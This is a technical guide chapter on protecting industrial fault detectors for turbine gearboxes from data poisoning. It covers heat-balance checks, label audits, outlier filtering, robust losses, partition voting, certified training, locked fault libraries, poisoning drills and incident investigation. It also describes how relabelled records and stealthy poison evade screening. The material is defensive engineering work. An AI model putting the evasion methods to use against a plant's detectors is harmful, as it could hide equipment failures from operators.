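The simplest checks use physical limits. A 2-megawatt turbine can't produce 3 megawatts for ten minutes, and a working thermometer rarely returns exactly 62.0°C for six hours. Unlike the 70°C rule in the earlier cleaning-script example, the limits should allow for everything the machine could do, even when failing.

A heat balance can catch altered readings that look reasonable on their own. Suppose a gearbox running at its full power of 2 megawatts turns 3% of that, or 60 kilowatts, into heat, and the oil cooler removes most of it. At a flow of 100 litres a minute, the oil loses about 2.9 kilowatts for each degree it cools. If it enters the cooler at 62°C and leaves at 44°C, the cooler is removing about 52 kilowatts, which is plausible. If someone has added 9 degrees to the inlet reading, the records show the oil cooling from 71°C to 44°C. The cooler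 would then be removing about 78 kilowatts, more heat than the gearbox produces.

If the balance is only accurate to 10%, an alteration of one or two degrees will go undetected. When the balance fails, the machine should be inspected, because the fault could be in the thermometer or in the gearbox, where worn gears also produce extra heat.

The comparison with neighbouring turbines described earlier can also expose false readings from one machine. It fails if someone has altered the readings from all the turbines, for example through a shared data-cleaning script.

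These checks work best for the baseline of a normal-behaviour model. To teach the model that 71°C is normal, an attacker has to put records of about 71°C into the baseline, where they stand out. The operator doesn't need to know straight away whether an attacker, a bad sensor or a worn bearing caused them, since they don't belong in the baseline in any of these cases. But the checks don't help against relabelling, because the relabelled readings are genuine.

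### Checking labels against other evidence

An auditor can look for false labels by checking them against the outside evidence described earlier, such as counts of metal particles in the oil, photographs and parts invoices. An invoice for a new bearing is a good reason to doubt a "healthy" label from the week before, but clean oil is a weaker reason to trust one, because the crew may have changed the oil just before taking the sample.

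Checking labels at random is inefficient. In the earlier example, a set of 10,000 records included 40 of early bearing wear, and someone relabelled 21 of those as healthy. An auditor who checks 100 labels at random has a 19% chance of picking at least one of the 21. If the auditor instead groups records with similar readings and checks five from each group, the chance of finding a false label in the bearing group is 98%.

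The auditor has to group the records by their readings, because a list of records labelled "worn" would contain only the 19 that are still labelled correctly. The calculation treats the records as independent. If they come from a few work orders, the auditor should check every work order.

### Automatic searches for suspect records

Outlier removal scores each record by how unusual it is, such as by its distance from the average healthy record, and removes those with the highest scores. It takes little computation and finds gross errors well. Operators often have to decide in advance how much to remove. If they remove the most unusual 5% of each class from a set with 200 worn records, they lose ten worn records even when nothing is wrong with the data.

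Label-error detection looks for labels that don't fit the readings. The operator trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and flags the disagreements. If an attacker has relabelled 10 of the 40 bearing records as "healthy", the model learns the correct label from the other 30, and the method flags the 10 false labels. If the attacker has relabelled 21, "healthy" is the majority label for that pattern, so a model that follows the majority agrees with the false labels and the method flags the 19 correct ones. An operator who accepted its corrections would then label all 40 records "healthy".

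A record's influence is how much the model's output changes when that record is left out of training. In the earlier remaining-life example, nine bearings had a correct label of 20 days and one had a false label of 220, so the model predicted 40 days. Leaving out the false record lowers the prediction by 20 days, while leaving out any other record raises it by about two, so the false record is easy to find.

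A record's influence is less revealing when many false records have the same effect on the model. With 21 healthy labels and 19 worn ones, the bearing pattern gets a wear score of 47.5%. Leaving out any one of the 40 changes the score by only about one percentage point, so none stands out. The direction of the change is more useful if the operator has a few verified cases of early bearing wear. Leaving out a false record improves the model's results on those cases, while leaving out a correct worn one makes them worse. The operator can't also use these cases as an independent test of the finished detector.

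Retraining a large model once for every record would take too long, so engineers often estimate each record's influence from the slope of the loss. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Abstract Gradient Training* that guarantees based on such estimates can be inaccurate for non-convex models, which include most neural networks. The estimates are better suited to deciding which records to inspect first.

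### Why most flagged records are clean

Suppose a training set of 100,000 records contains 50 poisoned ones. A very good filter might catch 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly flag 1% of the clean ones.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 45 | about 1,000 | about 1,045 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 98,950 | about 98,955 |

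Only about 4% of the flagged records are poisoned. To raise that share to half, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.045% of clean records. The five poisoned records that get through could be enough to hide a fault from the nearest-neighbour detector described earlier, one of the types that Ozbek and colleagues found most fragile.

A second filter's mistakes are usually related to the first's, because both tend to flag records that are unusual for a good reason. This limits how much the second filter helps. If it had the same error rates but its mistakes were unrelated, running it on the 1,045 flagged records would leave about 41 poisoned records and 10 clean ones flagged.

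A filter that flags unusual records can also flag genuine early faults. Suppose 40 of the clean records show early bearing wear, correctly labelled, and the filter flags 36 of them because they look as unusual as the poisoned records. Deleting everything the filter flags removes about 1% of the data but 90% of the examples of that fault. This is a greater loss than in the earlier example, where the attacker had to relabel 21 of 40 records to hide early bearing wear.

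Automatic deletion harms a normal-behaviour model in a different way. It improves the baseline by removing real faults, but it will also remove records of rare healthy operation, such as a start on a very cold morning. The detector may then raise a false alarm at every such start.

The filter should send flagged records to a person, who can keep them, correct them or set them aside, and who should record the reason. At five minutes each, 1,045 records would take about 87 hours to review. The review would probably take less time than that, because one decision can cover a run of consecutive records from the same machine. The operator should also count the examples of each fault type before and after screening, because a fall from 40 examples to 4 would be very hard to notice in the total number of records.

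### Training methods that limit a record's influence

Robust training leaves suspect records in the data but reduces their effect. A simple alarm can do this by using the median and the median absolute deviation, as described in the section on contaminated baselines. For a model trained by minimizing a loss, the equivalent is to change the loss.

With squared error, a record's pull on the model grows in proportion to the record's error. The Huber loss, a standard alternative, stops the pull from growing once the error passes a set limit. Suppose that limit is 10 days in the remaining-life example. The false record then pulls the prediction up with a strength of 10, and the nine correct records balance that pull when the prediction is 10/9 of a day above 20. The model predicts 21.1 days instead of 40, which is low enough to trigger an alarm set at 30 days.

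A trimmed loss ignores the worst-fitting records altogether. TRIM, the best-known version for regression, fits a model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, fits again to those, and repeats. In this example, the first fit is 40 days, which gives the false record an error of 180 days and the others errors of 20 days. TRIM therefore drops the false record, and the second fit is 20 days.

Trimming has the same drawback as deletion. A wear classifier that has not yet learned to recognise early bearing wear fits those 40 records badly. Trimming the worst-fitting 1% of a 10,000-record set removes 100 records, which could include all 40. The Huber loss keeps every record but limits the influence of those that fit badly, so thousands of healthy records may still outweigh the 40.

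### Tests against poison designed to pass

Filters that look for unusual records work only if poisoned records lie far from clean ones. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) identifies this assumption as the weak point of common screening methods. An attacker who expects screening can try to make poisoned records resemble clean ones.

In the best-known test of screening, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tried five methods. Two measured a record's distance from the average of its class, one looked for records that a first model fitted badly, one measured how far a record lay from the data's main directions of variation, and one measured the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Despite the screening, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a linear spam filter from 3% to 24%, and the error on film reviews from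 12% to 29%.

The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried all failed against the same screens. Screening is therefore still worth using against honest mistakes and attackers who haven't planned for it. The successful attacks also assumed that the attacker knew a lot, including the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. The researchers considered only automatic screening, and they acknowledge that a poisoned record their filters accept might still look wrong to a human expert, which is another reason for human review.

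#### The 2026 regression study

Remaining-life models and many normal-behaviour models rely on regression. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested linear regression on four public datasets covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household appliance energy use. They also tested neural networks on the loan and heart disease datasets. None of the data came from industrial equipment. The training sets ranged from 253 to 9,868 records, and up to 45% of the data was poisoned.

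The researchers varied how much the simulated attacker cared about staying hidden. More cautious attacks did less damage to an unprotected model, but the defences were less effective against them. Against the most cautious attacks, most of the defences they tested first (TRIM, the Huber loss and SEVER, which looks for records that pull the model in unusual directions) increased the model's error compared with using no defence. The Huber loss did poorly on every dataset except appliances. Even against attacks that made no attempt to hide, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned.

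The rejection setting probably explains part of this. TRIM and similar methods must be told how many records to reject, and the researchers chose 40% because the attacks went up to 45%. When only a small share of the data is poisoned, most of that 40% is good data. An operator who trimmed 1% would lose much less, but would have to guess the right percentage, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider impossible in practice because the attack is unknown. In a separate artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned records when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number.

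The proposed defence, BayesClean, doesn't need that number. It fits a regression that estimates its own uncertainty, σ, along with each prediction. It accepts records within 0.5σ of the prediction, flags those between 0.5σ and 1.5σ for inspection, and rejects the rest. Poisoned records that are inconsistent with the clean data increase σ, so the limits widen as the share of poison grows. BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, and was competitive below that.

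These limits would be hard to use in a plant. If a gearbox's temperatures vary around the prediction in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, BayesClean accepts 38% of clean records, flags 48% and rejects 13%. In a set of 100,000 clean records, about 48,000 would need inspection. The researchers avoided this in their experiments by rejecting all the flagged records. With σ at 2°C and a prediction of 62°C, the method also rejects everything above 65°C. That may be acceptable for a baseline, although it would make healthy running look less varied than it is. However, it would also remove the hot records that a wear classifier needs.

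DUTI, a method for finding records with a large influence on a small trusted set, also did well except on the Boston data, perhaps because it had only eight trusted records there, compared with 48 to 296 on the other datasets. DUTI's success with small trusted sets is probably the study's most useful result for operators, because most plants can thoroughly verify a few dozen records.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that poisoning a fifth of a training set is realistic because plants often buy many identical sensors, so an attacker who can break into one can break into the others with little extra effort. Their attacks raised the model's overall error and were not designed to hide one particular fault, so the study provides little evidence about the 50-in-100,000 case.

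### Voting among separately trained models

Unlike screening and robust losses, partition voting does not rely on guesses about what poisoned data looks like. In the version that *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes, the operator divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the answer that gets the most votes. A false record can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it.

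Suppose 51 models examine a gearbox, and 40 vote "worn" while 11 vote "healthy". Someone who changes one model's vote takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the lead of 29 shrinks by two. After 14 changed votes the result is 26 to 25 and still "worn". A fifteenth would overturn it. No change confined to 14 partitions can therefore alter this answer, however many records it involves and however clever the attacker is. For a lead of *d* votes among an odd number of models choosing between two answers, the guaranteed number of partitions is

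(*d* − 1) / 2.

This kind of guarantee is called a certificate. It also applies when the data is already poisoned, which is what an operator needs. If the poisoning affects up to 14 partitions, the clean data would have produced the same answer.

The number of altered records covered depends on how the operator assigns records to partitions. Levine and Feizi use a hash of each record's contents, so an edited record may move to a different partition. Such an edit counts as one removal and one addition, each of which can change a vote. The example above therefore covers 14 added or removed records but only seven edited ones. In a variant for false labels, the partition depends only on the readings, so changing a label doesn't move the record and the example covers 14 label changes.

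One false work order can relabel 8,496 records, as in the earlier example. A hash would scatter those records over all 51 partitions, making the certificate useless. It makes more sense to put all the records from one gearbox in the same partition, so that a false work order for that gearbox affects only one vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to related records like these, provided that changing one record can't move another to a different partition.

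The method can also protect against backdoors. The same certificate applies if the 40-to-11 vote is on a reading that contains the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on a model trained on clean data.

#### What happens to rare faults

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, so it is less accurate than one trained on all of it. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, but not always enough.

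| Images | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed images tolerated, for at least half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Animals and vehicles | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
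| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

These results from Levine and Feizi involve images, but the traffic-sign test resembles the problem of rare faults because each model had few examples of each kind of sign. With 43 kinds of sign, each of the 50 models saw about 18 examples per kind on average. With 100 models, the average was nine, and accuracy fell from 89% to 56%.

A gearbox detector would have far fewer examples. Forty records of early bearing wear spread over 51 partitions average less than one per partition. If a hash assigns them, about 23 of the models get no example and about 18 get exactly one. Grouping the records by gearbox makes this worse, since the 40 may come from only four machines. If the records are not grouped and six models learn the fault, the vote on a new case of it is 45 to 6 for "healthy". The certificate guarantees that no change confined to 19 partitions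 would alter this wrong answer, because it covers only whether an answer is stable, not whether it is correct.

With fewer models, each trains on more examples, but five models can tolerate changes in at most two partitions. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record to train several models, although one false record can then affect several votes.

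Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a better way to use fewer models. The ordinary certificate assumes that a single false label can change a model's vote. They instead calculate how many false labels it takes to change each model's vote. Suppose 11 models vote 8 to 3. The ordinary certificate covers two false labels, because changing three votes overturns the result. If each of those votes takes at least five false labels to change, an attacker needs at least 15, so their certificate covers 14.

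On the animal and vehicle images, this method certified half of the correctly classified test images against 219 false labels when it used ten models, and against 173 when it used 1,000. A single model trained on all the data often did even better. The exact calculation covers only false labels, and for neural networks it is exact only if they are infinitely wide, so it is an approximation for real networks.

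Fewer partitions would help a gearbox detector, but the certificate would still be weak for rare faults. Splitting 40 bearing records across 11 partitions leaves three or four in each, so two false labels might be enough to change a model's vote. An 8-to-3 vote would then be safe against only five false labels.

Shared data preparation can also invalidate a certificate without anyone noticing. If the operator scales every reading by the average and spread of the whole dataset, one extreme false record changes the input to all 51 models. Levine and Feizi found this kind of mistake in code they had borrowed and corrected it by scaling each part separately. They also had to keep the order of the records and the random numbers used in training constant, so that a model would change only if its own data did.

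### Certificates for ordinary training

Certificates also exist for a single model trained in nearly the usual way. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tracks the range of values that each of the model's parameters could reach if some of the data were false.

In a simplified example, one of those numbers is the alarm temperature, and each training step uses a batch of 100 records. The program limits each record's pull on the alarm temperature to 1°C in either direction, then moves the temperature by a tenth of the average pull. If up to two records in each batch could be false, replacing them changes the average pull by at most 0.04°C and the alarm temperature by at most 0.004°C. After 100 steps, the alarm temperature could be off by up to 0.4°C. If training ends at 67°C, the possible range is 66.6 to 67.4°C. A reading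 of 72°C is above that whole range, so poisoning within the assumed limits can't stop it from setting off the alarm. In a real model the range grows faster, because early poison also changes the pull of later records.

The researchers applied this method to household electricity data, medical scans and steering angles for self-driving cars. It usually took less than twice the normal training time, while the partition vote they compared it with needed 3,000 models. But they compared the two only on handwritten digits with false labels, and there the vote's guarantees were at least as strong in every setting.

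The test on medical scans came closest to the rare-fault problem. The researchers took a model already trained on the other eye conditions and trained it to recognize the rarest one, using batches in which half the scans showed that condition. Once about 20% of those scans could have false labels, the guaranteed accuracy was no better than the model's before this training. In the bearing example, the attacker gave false labels to 21 of 40 records, or 53%.

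The guarantees leave out a good deal:

- The limit on false records applies to each batch. To cover 50 false records anywhere in the data, the operator has to allow for all 50 landing in the same batch, which makes a guarantee for batches of 100 nearly useless.
- Some certificates assume that the attacker changes each reading only slightly. They don't cover a temperature that is 9 degrees too high.
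- The ranges widen quickly in deep networks and over long training, so useful guarantees often require larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual.
- A certificate for the model doesn't cover an alarm threshold that the operator later sets from other data.

Exact calculations avoid the unnecessary widening but work only on tiny problems. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) found the worst possible poisoning for single-layer models trained on 80 to 320 records. On one set of 100 records, they could prove the exact answer within an hour only when five or fewer labels were false. The earlier methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% in any of these tests. The exact result holds only for one starting point and one order of the data.

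Detectors that keep retraining need a different kind of guarantee, because an attacker can watch how the model responds and adjust the next batch of poisoned data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops certificates against these adaptive attacks.

### Choosing a method

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the examples and studies above. None of the studies measured the effect of these methods on rare equipment faults.

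| Method | Cost | Protection | Effect on rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering checks | Some set-up time, then little | False readings larger than the measurement error | None, if a person reviews the failures |
| Label audit | Hours of work for each fault type | False labels, deliberate or not | Improves detection |
| Outlier filter with automatic deletion | Very low | Gross errors and careless poisoning | Can remove most examples |
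| Outlier filter with review | About 87 hours for 1,045 records | The same, plus some poison that an expert would recognise | Small, if reviewers know what early wear looks like |
| Influence on verified faults | Moderate computing, plus a few dozen verified cases | False records that hide those faults | Improves detection of the verified types only |
| Huber or trimmed loss | Very low | A small share of badly wrong values | The model may ignore a rare fault |
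| Partition voting | Dozens of models to train and run | Any change confined to a known number of partitions | Severe with only a few examples |
| Certificate for ordinary training | Up to about twice the training time | A stated number of false records per batch | Little direct harm, but the guarantee is weak |

For a detector with 40 wear records, the label audit should come first. Checking all 40 against invoices, photographs and oil tests, at half an hour each, takes about 20 hours, less than a quarter of the time needed to review the filter's 1,045 flagged records. Partition voting becomes reasonable for common faults. With 2,000 verified records of one fault from a few hundred gearboxes, each of the 51 models would learn from about 39 examples.

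## Testing, watching and recovering a detector

Screening and robust training can both fail on rare faults, so the operator also has to test whether the finished model still catches them. The test is useful only if its cases come from a source free of altered records.

### Why the usual test passes a poisoned model

Data scientists often set aside a random fifth of their records for testing. In the earlier bearing example, that gives 2,000 test records, of which about 40 come from worn equipment and eight of those show early bearing wear. If someone relabelled every early bearing record before the split, those eight are labelled "healthy" in the test set. The poisoned model also classifies them as healthy, so they count as correct. If the model catches the other 32, the measured miss rate is zero, while the true rate is 20%. Breaking the results down by fault type doesn't reveal the problem,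 because no test record still has the label "early bearing wear".

An accidental labelling error had a similar effect in the CARE wind-turbine data. According to the version notes in Fraunhofer IEE's *Wind Turbine SCADA Data For Early Fault Detection* (2025), one case was labelled "normal" until version 5, although a gearbox bearing was damaged during the test period. Anyone testing detectors on the earlier versions would have scored a detector that missed the damage higher on this case than one that raised the alarm.

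### Building the locked fault library

A locked fault library is a set of verified fault cases that the training process cannot access and that the operator uses only for testing. Each case should contain the raw readings from a healthy period up to the repair, the inspection report, photographs of the damaged part and the model of the machine. Someone outside the team that builds the detector should confirm each case.

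The best test cases are confirmed failures from the operator's own machines. Bench tests can add more cases. An engineer who cuts a groove of known depth into a bearing knows how severe the damage is, but a bearing that wore out over five years may vibrate differently. Simulated faults, such as a gradual rise added to a healthy turbine's oil temperature readings, are the easiest to produce. They show how small a rise the detector can catch, but the result applies to a real fault only if that fault produces a similar rise. Results from the three sources belong in separate columns, because in a combined score a hundred easily detected simulated faults could outweigh several missed real ones.

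All the cases from one machine should go into either the development data or the final test set, because training on a gearbox's May readings gives a model an unfair advantage on the same gearbox's June readings. Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, applied this rule to the CARE data. They used a hash of each turbine's identity to choose 13 of the 36 turbines for the final test, so neither the fault labels nor the model's results could affect the choice. They then compared 100 versions of their detector on the other 23 turbines and ran only the best version on the 13 test turbines.

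An operator can copy that restraint. If a team tries 50 models on the library and keeps the best, the library becomes part of the training process, even though no model trained on it. A separate account should run the test and report only the counts, and a log should record how often anyone uses the library.

### Comparing three models on the same faults

The operator runs the candidate model, the model now in service, and the frozen reference model on every case in the library. These results are invented.

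| Fault | Cases | Frozen model caught | Current model caught | Candidate caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early bearing wear | 12 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Late bearing damage | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gear tooth damage | 28 | 23 | 24 | 27 |
| Oil cooler fault | 40 | 33 | 34 | 37 |
| All | 100 | 86 | 88 | 88 |

The candidate model catches as many faults overall as the current model, but its miss rate for early bearing wear has risen from 17% to 67%. If it misses six of these cases that the current model catches, and catches none that the current model misses, chance is an unlikely explanation. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all six would be for the worse only once in 64 times.

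The frozen model is there because the current one may already be poisoned, or may have got slightly worse with each release.

The report should also break the miss rate down by severity and machine model. A detector that recognises a failing bearing only two days before it seizes has a low miss rate for late damage but is not much use for planning a repair. Four faults, three severities and three machine models make 36 combinations, so 100 cases give an average of fewer than three per combination. With so few cases, it makes more sense to report counts than percentages.

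Before anyone sees the test results, the operator should write down what would block a release. For this gearbox, a reasonable rule would block any candidate that misses two or more cases of one fault type that either older model caught, or even one severe case. The operator should also set a limit on false alarms, measured on healthy cases that include difficult ones such as cold starts. Someone outside the team can be allowed to override a block, with a written reason. A blocked model isn't necessarily poisoned, but it shouldn't go into service until somebody knows why it got worse.

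### How many faults are enough

If a detector's true recall is 95%, its chance of catching 59 independent faults in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With a lower recall the chance is smaller still. A detector that catches all 59 therefore supports the claim that recall is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Quality Digest gives the general formula, which manufacturers call the success run theorem:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*),

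where *n* is the number of cases, *C* the confidence and *R* the recall. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, describe the same count of 59 as common in nuclear safety analysis, where it refers to runs of a computer model. Turned round, the formula gives the lowest recall that a perfect result supports.

| Independent faults, all caught | Recall supported at 95% confidence |
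|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 45 | 94% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One miss raises the requirement for 95% recall from 59 cases to 93.

Each case has to be a separate fault, not a separate reading. *SCADA dataset of a 2 MW SIEMENS wind turbine drivetrain*, a public record published in 2026, has 4,320 readings of each signal from 30 days in which researchers looked for early signs of a gearbox fault, but it counts as one case in this calculation. The cases also have to resemble future faults, and the result applies only to the mix of faults tested. If three of the 59 cases are early bearing wear, catching all three supports a recall of only 37% for that fault.

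#### When there are only five

Few plants have 59 confirmed examples of any one fault. If a detector catches all five of a plant's confirmed bearing failures, the operator should report "five of five, which supports a recall of at least 55% at 95% confidence" rather than a recall of 100%.

For a normal-behaviour model, all five failures can stay in the library because training needs no faults, but they then can't also be used to set the alarm threshold. A wear classifier needs failures to learn from, so the operator can train it five times, each time leaving out a different failure and testing on it. This checks the design and the training data, but not the exact model that goes into service.

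Failures from other operators, public datasets and bench tests can fill some of the gap, but they come from different machines and should be reported in a separate column. Testers can also add the temperature rise from each of the five failures to healthy data from 100 turbines. The resulting 500 test cases show whether the detector works across different sites and seasons, but they contain only five patterns of failure, so the supported recall stays at 55%.

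Adding a sensor may help more than additional modelling. Begun and Schlickewei (2024), in *Data Requirements and Prediction Scaling for Long-Term Failure Forecasts in Wind Turbines*, reviewed 43 articles and found that forecasts generally reached further ahead in studies with larger datasets. Studies with vibration sensors were an exception, and some gave months of warning from two or three turbine-years of data. These warning times are optimistic because the review counted each study's best forecasts and ignored false alarms and missed failures.

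Whatever else the operator does, five examples are too few to justify cancelling inspections.

### What real fault evidence looks like

*CARE to Compare* provides some of the best public evidence on turbine faults, but much of it is still uncertain. Its 95 cases come from an onshore wind farm in Portugal and two offshore farms in Germany. Each case has a year of ten-minute readings for training and 4 to 98 days for testing. After the correction in version 5, 45 cases lead up to a fault and 50 are normal. Even if a detector caught all 45 faults, the evidence would fall just short of establishing 95% recall across all fault types combined.

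The Portuguese farm's logbook gave only the time of each fault, so the researchers estimated from the readings when the trouble began. They excluded the 14 days before each fault from the normal training data. Chesterman and colleagues discard four months, so some early wear may have remained in the Portuguese training data. In the German data, the operators had replaced missing values with zeros, so a long run of zeros can mean a stopped machine or a lost connection.

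The CARE score combines four measures:

- Coverage compares the flagged readings with the labelled ones in each fault case.
- Accuracy is the share of readings in normal cases that the detector leaves unflagged, and it counts double.
- Reliability applies the same kind of comparison to whole cases. A counter goes up by one for each flagged reading and down by one for each unflagged reading, and an alarm counts once it reaches 72, which takes at least 12 hours.
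- Earliness gives full credit for readings flagged in the first half of the fault period, then less and less until the fault occurs.

Coverage and reliability use F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. A detector that misses half the faults but never raises a false alarm scores 0.83, while one that catches every fault, but with half its alarms false, scores 0.56. This weighting is a poor choice for spotting poisoning that hides a fault, though operators who are tired of false alarms may like it.

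In the original benchmark, an autoencoder scored 0.66 and random guessing 0.5. Liu and colleagues' PCA detector scored 0.506 on their 13 locked turbines. It raised false alarms in only four of the 19 normal cases, against 17 for a simple isolation forest, but it missed 13 of the 18 faults, including all five at the Portuguese farm. On the turbines used to choose the method, it had missed 14 of 27 faults, so its miss rate rose from 52% to 72% while its score fell only from 0.544 to 0.506. With so few faults, some of the rise could be chance. The detector missed these faults even though nobody had poisoned the data, so an operator needs to know how a clean detector performs on real faults before blaming an attacker for a miss.

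### Running a poisoning drill

In a poisoning drill, the operator alters a known share of the training records on an isolated copy, retrains the model and measures how often it misses a particular fault. The copy needs to be disconnected from the historian. If the operator also lists the hashes of the altered files, the normal training program can reject any that someone later copies to the wrong folder.

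Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, did something similar with 50,000 photographs. A clean model classified about 89% of test images correctly. With 1.5%, 2% and 2.5% of the training images poisoned, accuracy fell to 82%, 77% and 70%. Each extra half a percentage point did more damage than the last, so a test at one level would have been a poor predictor of accuracy at the next.

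For a gearbox detector, the drill should change whole work orders, not single records. Suppose the training set has 30 work orders for early bearing wear and the library has 20 separate cases of it. At each level, the operator relabels a random selection of work orders as healthy, retrains from scratch and repeats this five times. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Work orders relabelled | Cases missed in the median run | Cases missed in the worst run |
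|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 (0%) | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| 3 of 30 (10%) | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| 6 of 30 (20%) | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 9 of 30 (30%) | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 12 of 30 (40%) | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| 15 of 30 (50%) | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The graph of the median is nearly flat up to 20% and steep after 30%. The operator can then check this curve against the release rule. A median run with six false work orders misses one more case than the clean model and passes, while one with nine misses two more and may be blocked. Six false work orders could therefore usually get through, causing about one extra missed fault in 20. This result would offer little reassurance if all 30 work orders came from the same technician.

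The gap between the two columns at 30% shows that some selections do far more harm than others, and five random tries were enough to find a bad one. A person who chose the work orders deliberately could probably do the same damage with fewer. The curve therefore shows the harm from careless poisoning, and the worst possible harm is at least as great. A drill with labels does not test for hidden triggers, and a new model design needs a new drill.

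### Watching the detector in service

Suppose the detector misses 20% of bearing failures and a separate vibration alarm misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, only 6% of failures go undetected. If someone then poisons the detector so that it misses every bearing failure, the alarm still catches 70% of them.

A second alarm only works if it learns nothing from the same data. Begun and Schlickewei point out that vibration data gives fundamentally different information from SCADA data, with much finer timing. But a vibration model trained on the same false work orders would still learn the same false labels. Those labels wouldn't affect a fixed limit from the bearing's manufacturer or a sensor that counts metal particles in the oil.

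Every repair also tests the detector. When a crew removes a part, someone should record its condition before looking up the model's prediction. If the library gave a miss rate of 20% for bearing wear, the detector should miss about two of the next ten worn bearings. At that rate, six or more misses would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so they would be a good reason to stop retraining and investigate.

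Repairs mostly follow alarms, however, so they reveal few misses. The operator should also open up a random sample of the machines that the detector classifies as healthy. *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) calculates sample sizes for small fixed populations, in that case nuclear weapons. With 40 items, testing 17 and finding no defect gives 90% confidence that at least 90% of the 40 are sound. An unlimited population would require 22 tests. The smaller sample suits an annual check of 40 gearboxes, but the release test still requires 59 faults because its result must apply to faults that haven't happened yet.

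Some limits should not depend on any model. If a turbine has to stop when its oil reaches 80°C, the protection system should enforce that rule. The detector can signal for an earlier stop, but it shouldn't be able to raise the limit, delay the shutdown or silence its alarm. The shutdown needs its own thermometer, because a false low reading from a shared one would disable both the shutdown and the detector. Technicians should also test the shutdown by triggering it. The limit reduces the damage from a missed fault, but it doesn't replace the detector, because it won't detect early wear and a bearing can fail with the oil at 70°C.

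### A gearbox fails without warning

A bearing seizes in September, although the detector's wear score never rose above 0.22 and the alarm was set at 0.5. Before the cause is known, the operator should stop all retraining, switch the fleet to the frozen model and keep the independent alarms on. Someone should copy the controller's logs before anyone resets it, and also copy the historian's records, the work orders and their edit history, and the model file and its training manifest. The broken bearing is also evidence, because a laboratory can often tell from its surfaces whether it wore for months or cracked suddenly. If it cracked suddenly, no detector of slow wear would have caught the fault.

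The investigators then run the readings from before the failure through both the service model and the frozen one.

| Explanation | Readings before the failure | Frozen model on those readings | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure or false live readings | Disagree with a second sensor or the bearing's condition | Usually no alarm | Nothing wrong |
| Drift, or a baseline that followed the wear | Genuine and slowly rising | Alarm | Genuine readings, with wear accepted as normal |
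| Ordinary model error | Genuine, but the fault is faint or unfamiliar | Often no alarm | Correct labels, few similar faults |
| Poisoning | Genuine and similar to known faults | Alarm, if it predates the poisoning | Similar faults labelled healthy, or false readings in the baseline |

In this case the frozen model gives the readings a score of 0.81, which makes a dead sensor or a faint fault unlikely. The investigators search the training data for similar readings and find 21 records labelled healthy, although invoices show that crews replaced those bearings.

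Automatic tracing might suggest which training records to check, but it doesn't prove that they were poisoned. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li, Li and colleagues found that even the most advanced influence estimates didn't reliably trace a single wrong prediction back to the poisoned records behind it.

Retraining gives better evidence. On an isolated copy, the investigators correct the 21 bearing labels, train again and get a score of 0.74. As a control, they correct 21 other doubtful labels instead and get 0.23. The bearing labels therefore caused the miss. The repair to the model is the same whether or not anyone intended this. One account changing all the labels on the same evening, long after the inspections, would suggest intent, whereas a technician writing "no fault found" on each visit over three years may only have been acting out of habit.

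#### Rolling back and retraining

Suppose the false labels date from February and the operator trained new versions of the detector in January, April and July. If the July version fails, the operator would need to restore January's, because April's was trained on the same false labels. The January version will probably raise more false alarms because its training data predates recent repairs, and the operator may have to put up with those for a few weeks.

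To train the new model, the data team should start from the last snapshot whose records still agree with outside evidence, then add later records only after reviewing them. The team should correct the 21 false labels to "worn" instead of deleting them, which would leave only 19 of the 40 examples of early bearing wear. The September failure belongs in the locked library so that the operator can test the new detector on it, because it is the only case the old detector is known to have missed.

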